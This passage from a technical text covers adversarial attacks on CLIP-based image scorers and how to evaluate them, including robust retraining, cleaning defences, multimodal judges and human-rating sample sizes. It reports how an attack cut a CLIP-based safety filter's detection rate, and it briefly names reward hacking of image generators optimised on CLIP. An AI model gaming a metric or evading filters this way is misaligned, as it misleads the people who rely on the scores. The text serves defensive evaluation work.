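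These tests compare images with images, so they don't establish how well a retrained CLIP would score an image against a text. FARE is a better candidate for that than TeCoA, because it keeps the embeddings close to the original ones, so they still work with CLIP's text network. FARE also did better at sorting pictures into safe and unsafe by finding the most similar labelled picture. Without an attack, it correctly sorted 92.2 percent of unsafe pictures, compared with 79.0 percent for TeCoA (both with a ConvNeXt image network). After an attack of 8 levels, twice the size used in training, FARE got 75.0 percent right, while ordinary CLIP got 4.2 percent.

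Retraining makes the models less accurate at classifying ordinary photographs. In Ganz and Elad's experiment, robust training also narrowed the gap between good and poor matches. A retrained scorer may therefore need more images to detect a real difference.

*LipSim* offers a mathematical guarantee, which adversarial training doesn't. Its network $f$ is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output can't move further than its input:

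$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

Suppose the metric has to decide whether picture $a$ or picture $b$ is closer to the reference $x$. If the embeddings have length 1, the answer depends on the sign of $f(x) \cdot (f(a) - f(b))$. A change to the reference can move this number by at most $\|\delta\|_2 \|f(a)-f(b)\|_2$, so the judgment can't flip as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{|f(x) \cdot (f(a) - f(b))|}{\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2}$$

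If the numerator is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.5, no change smaller than 0.2 can reverse the answer. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image is about an eighth of one 8-bit brightness level per value. The guarantee also means only that the answer will stay the same, not that it was right. Under the larger attack in the table, LipSim did much worse on NIGHTS than the retrained CLIP networks, which have no guarantee.

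CLIPScore also depends on a text network, which small changes to the wording can disturb. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE's idea to CLIP's text network. This raised the network's accuracy at identifying a news item's topic from 44.5 to 63.3 percent when an attacker could change one character in the item. Only models with both networks retrained resisted attacks on both images and text. In the canoe case, the evaluator chooses the text, so the image network is the more urgent concern.

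### Small pixel budgets and diffusion-made changes

All the attacks in Croce and colleagues' table change the image by only a few brightness levels. An attack that steers a diffusion model can make much larger changes and still produce a natural-looking image. For example, it could add fog that brightens a quarter of a 224 by 224 picture by 40 levels, ten times the 4 levels in the table. The foggy picture's straight-line distance from the original would be about 30, while Croce and colleagues' other test allowed a distance of 3.

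Training a network against small changes doesn't determine how it should respond to fog, and a good scorer shouldn't always ignore fog. Croce and colleagues confirmed that sufficiently strong attacks reduce their metrics' accuracy to zero, as a check that the attacks worked. Some loss is unavoidable, because an attack without limits can replace the whole picture.

A retrained scorer is still useful for such images, because a diffusion-made attack may combine visible changes with faint patterns. An evaluator could score each image and its exemplar with both ordinary CLIP and a FARE version of the same model. If only the ordinary score falls, faint patterns are the more likely cause. If both scores fall by similar amounts relative to each score's usual spread, the image has probably changed visibly, although an attack that fools both networks is also possible.

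### Cleaning the image before scoring

An evaluator can process the image so that an adversarial pattern no longer works, instead of changing the scorer. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 defences for reference-free quality metrics, most of which process the image. The tests used 14 attacks, all designed to raise the metric's score, against seven metrics. They used 1,000 photographs with human quality ratings, or smaller subsets for the slowest methods.

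The table gives results for some of the defences. "Error" is the average difference between the score of the attacked, cleaned image and the score of the original photograph, as a percentage of the metric's range. "Correlation" is the rank correlation between the metric and human ratings. A *fixed* attack ignores the defence, while an *adaptive* one uses the defence's gradients as well as the metric's.

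| Defence | Correlation, no attack | Error, fixed attack | Correlation, fixed attack | Error, adaptive attack | Correlation, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60.3 | 0.453 | – | – |
| Mirror image | 0.768 | 9.8 | 0.710 | 88.3 | 0.356 |
| JPEG | 0.735 | 10.6 | 0.718 | – | – |
| JPEG with usable gradients | 0.729 | 11.9 | 0.703 | 32.4 | 0.651 |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 16.8 | 0.693 | 55.7 | 0.567 |
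| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 18.3 | 0.347 | 49.2 | 0.278 |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 17.5 | 0.549 | 27.6 | 0.466 |

Mirroring the image takes almost no time and works very well against a fixed attack, because the adversarial pattern no longer lines up with the features it was made for. But mirroring is one of the worst defences in the benchmark when the attacker expects it. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that no defence works in every scenario.

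An attack transferred from a classifier is closer to the fixed case, because the attacker doesn't take the scorer or its defences into account. But most attacks in the benchmark used the metric's own gradients, and the patterns they produce may be especially fragile. Attacks that transfer well often depend less on the exact position of pixels, so mirroring or compression may remove less of their effect. Gushchin and colleagues didn't test how attacks transfer between defences, and their seven metrics measure image quality rather than how well an image matches a text.

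Adversarial changes made with diffusion models are particularly hard to remove. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which brings the image closer to those the model typically generates. Hu and colleagues found that this clearly weakened MI-FGSM, which adds visible noise, but had a limited effect on their own diffusion-based attack. It even increased the success rate of AdvDiff, another diffusion-based attack. An image made by a diffusion model is already close to what such models generate, so DiffPure should change it little.

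DiffPure also took about 2.6 seconds per image in the benchmark and made the metrics much less accurate on unattacked photographs. It may repair flaws that a quality metric ought to penalise. Whatever cleaning method evaluators choose, they should also apply it to the exemplars, so that they don't mistake its effect on the scores for an effect of the attack.

Some defences also offer guarantees. *Median smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the median score, which limits how much any sufficiently small change to the image can move the result. In the benchmark, this limit averaged 1.3 percent of the metric's range. Some related methods that first remove the noise with a diffusion model kept a correlation of 0.76 under attack, but Gushchin and colleagues tested these on only ten images per attack. All of the methods with guarantees are slow.

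Mirroring images may be more useful as a warning than as a defence. Mirroring a picture of a canoe should barely change its CLIPScore, because the picture still shows a canoe. If mirroring changes the scores of attacked images much more than those of their exemplars, the attacked images' scores probably depend on a fragile pattern. A small change doesn't rule out transfer, because a sturdier pattern could survive mirroring.

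### Scorers of a different kind

Using several CLIP models seems an easy way to avoid depending on one network. Averaging their scores reduces errors that differ from model to model but not errors they share. If each scorer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over $k$ scorers is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.6, averaging five scorers reduces the variance by only 32 percent, and adding more can't reduce it by more than 40 percent in total. If the attack lowers all their scores by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that shift. Disagreement between scorers is often more informative than their average, so the crossed design compares their individual responses.

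A scorer can also have the same weaknesses as CLIP even if it isn't obviously based on CLIP. LAION, which compiles public collections of images and captions, filters out unsafe images with a small classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input. When Croce and colleagues attacked the CLIP network without using any knowledge of this classifier, the share of unsafe images it caught fell from 99.6 to 28.2 percent. Combining scorers can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Adding a detector based on FARE raised the share of unsafe images caught to 91.0 percent, but the combination correctly passed only 9.3 percent of attacked safe images.

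A multimodal model that answers questions about pictures is a more distinct alternative. An evaluator can ask it whether the picture shows a canoe, or have it rate how well the picture fits the text. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared such a judge with people on 120 generated images. The model and the people agreed 91 percent of the time on whether an unwanted concept was absent. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.71 for fit to the prompt and 0.77 for image quality.

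A correlation of 0.71 means the judge's ratings account for about half of the variation in the human ratings. With 120 images, the uncertainty range is roughly 0.61 to 0.79. The judge can help compare averages over many pictures, but it is too imprecise to determine what a single picture shows. The images came from a method for leaving things out of pictures, not from an attack, so agreement could be lower on attacked images.

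Hu and colleagues' experiment with four vehicles showed that attacks transfer to two models of this type, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Both are small by 2026 standards, and newer models may resist better. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a diffusion-based attack that transferred well between CLIP, BLIP and two other image-and-text models, in both image search and question answering. It also describes a diffusion-based attack aimed at commercial multimodal models. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from a CLIP model, so it isn't an independent check on CLIPScore. Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should therefore find out which image network the judge uses, if its developer has published this.

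One safeguard is to withhold the attacked image from the judge. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested attacks on models that describe images. Its judge received the clean image and the descriptions, but not the attacked image, and had a different architecture from the model under attack. For generated images, a judge could confirm that the exemplar shows a canoe, and MS-SSIM could then measure the distance between the exemplar and the attacked copy. This would make the exemplar method less dependent on a classifier, because an exemplar pushed towards the right label would also have to fool the judge, but the check wouldn't detect a small change that spoils the canoe.

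### How many images people need to rate

Human ratings are the only check here that doesn't depend on another vision network. They are slow and expensive, but a random sample is often enough. If about 90 percent of the attacked pictures still show a canoe, rating 138 of them estimates that share to within 5 percentage points. With no prior estimate of the share, the same precision requires 385 ratings. If raters find no spoiled pictures in a sample of 300, the true rate is probably below 1 percent.

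Comparing attacked images with exemplars takes more ratings. If 90 percent of exemplars receive a given rating, people would have to rate about 200 exemplars and 200 attacked images to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 80 percent among the attacked images. Detecting a fall to 85 percent would take nearly 700 of each. If people instead choose between each attacked image and its exemplar, the test needs about 200 pairs if they would prefer the exemplar 60 percent of the time, and nearly 800 if they would prefer it 55 percent of the time.

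These figures assume that the images are independent, so the sample should cover many labels rather than many images of the same few objects. Having several people rate each image reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it doesn't replace rating more images.

Human ratings of a small sample can also correct an automatic judge. Suppose a multimodal model approves 84 percent of 6,000 attacked pictures. In a random sample of 300, people approve 88 percent and the model approves 85 percent. Adding this 3-point difference to the model's 84 percent gives an estimate of 87 percent. If people and the model disagree on only 5 percent of the sample, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.7 points when using the human ratings alone. The correction works even if the attack has biased the model, provided the sample comes from the attacked pictures. If people and the model disagree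 often, the human ratings alone give a more precise estimate.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes CLIPScores for attacked images should name the exact network and weights of both the surrogate and the scorer. They should also report the exemplars' scores, add results from at least one scorer with a different image network and different training, and include human ratings of a random sample.

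Suppose attacked images of canoes have an average CLIPScore of 0.71 and their exemplars average 0.76. An unrelated judge approves equal shares of both, and people who see the pairs choose the exemplar as the better match 51 percent of the time. With enough pairs, the lower CLIPScore would be good evidence that the attack transferred to the metric. If people chose the exemplar 75 percent of the time, at least part of the drop would reflect a real change in the images. We couldn't distinguish these cases from the exemplars' scores alone.

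This much checking makes sense in research on adversarial images, where every picture comes from a process designed to fool a vision model. In ordinary image generation, the risk depends on what the developers optimised. If they trained a generator on PickScore or used CLIP to choose among its outputs, a higher CLIPScore could come from reward hacking, and the gain needs to be confirmed by people and by a scorer that doesn't use CLIP. Choosing between versions of a generator by CLIPScore also counts as optimisation. If nothing in the generator's training, guidance or selection used CLIP or a related network, there is much less reason to suspect an adversarial effect. CLIPScore would still make its ordinary errors, such as giving some noisy pictures higher scores.
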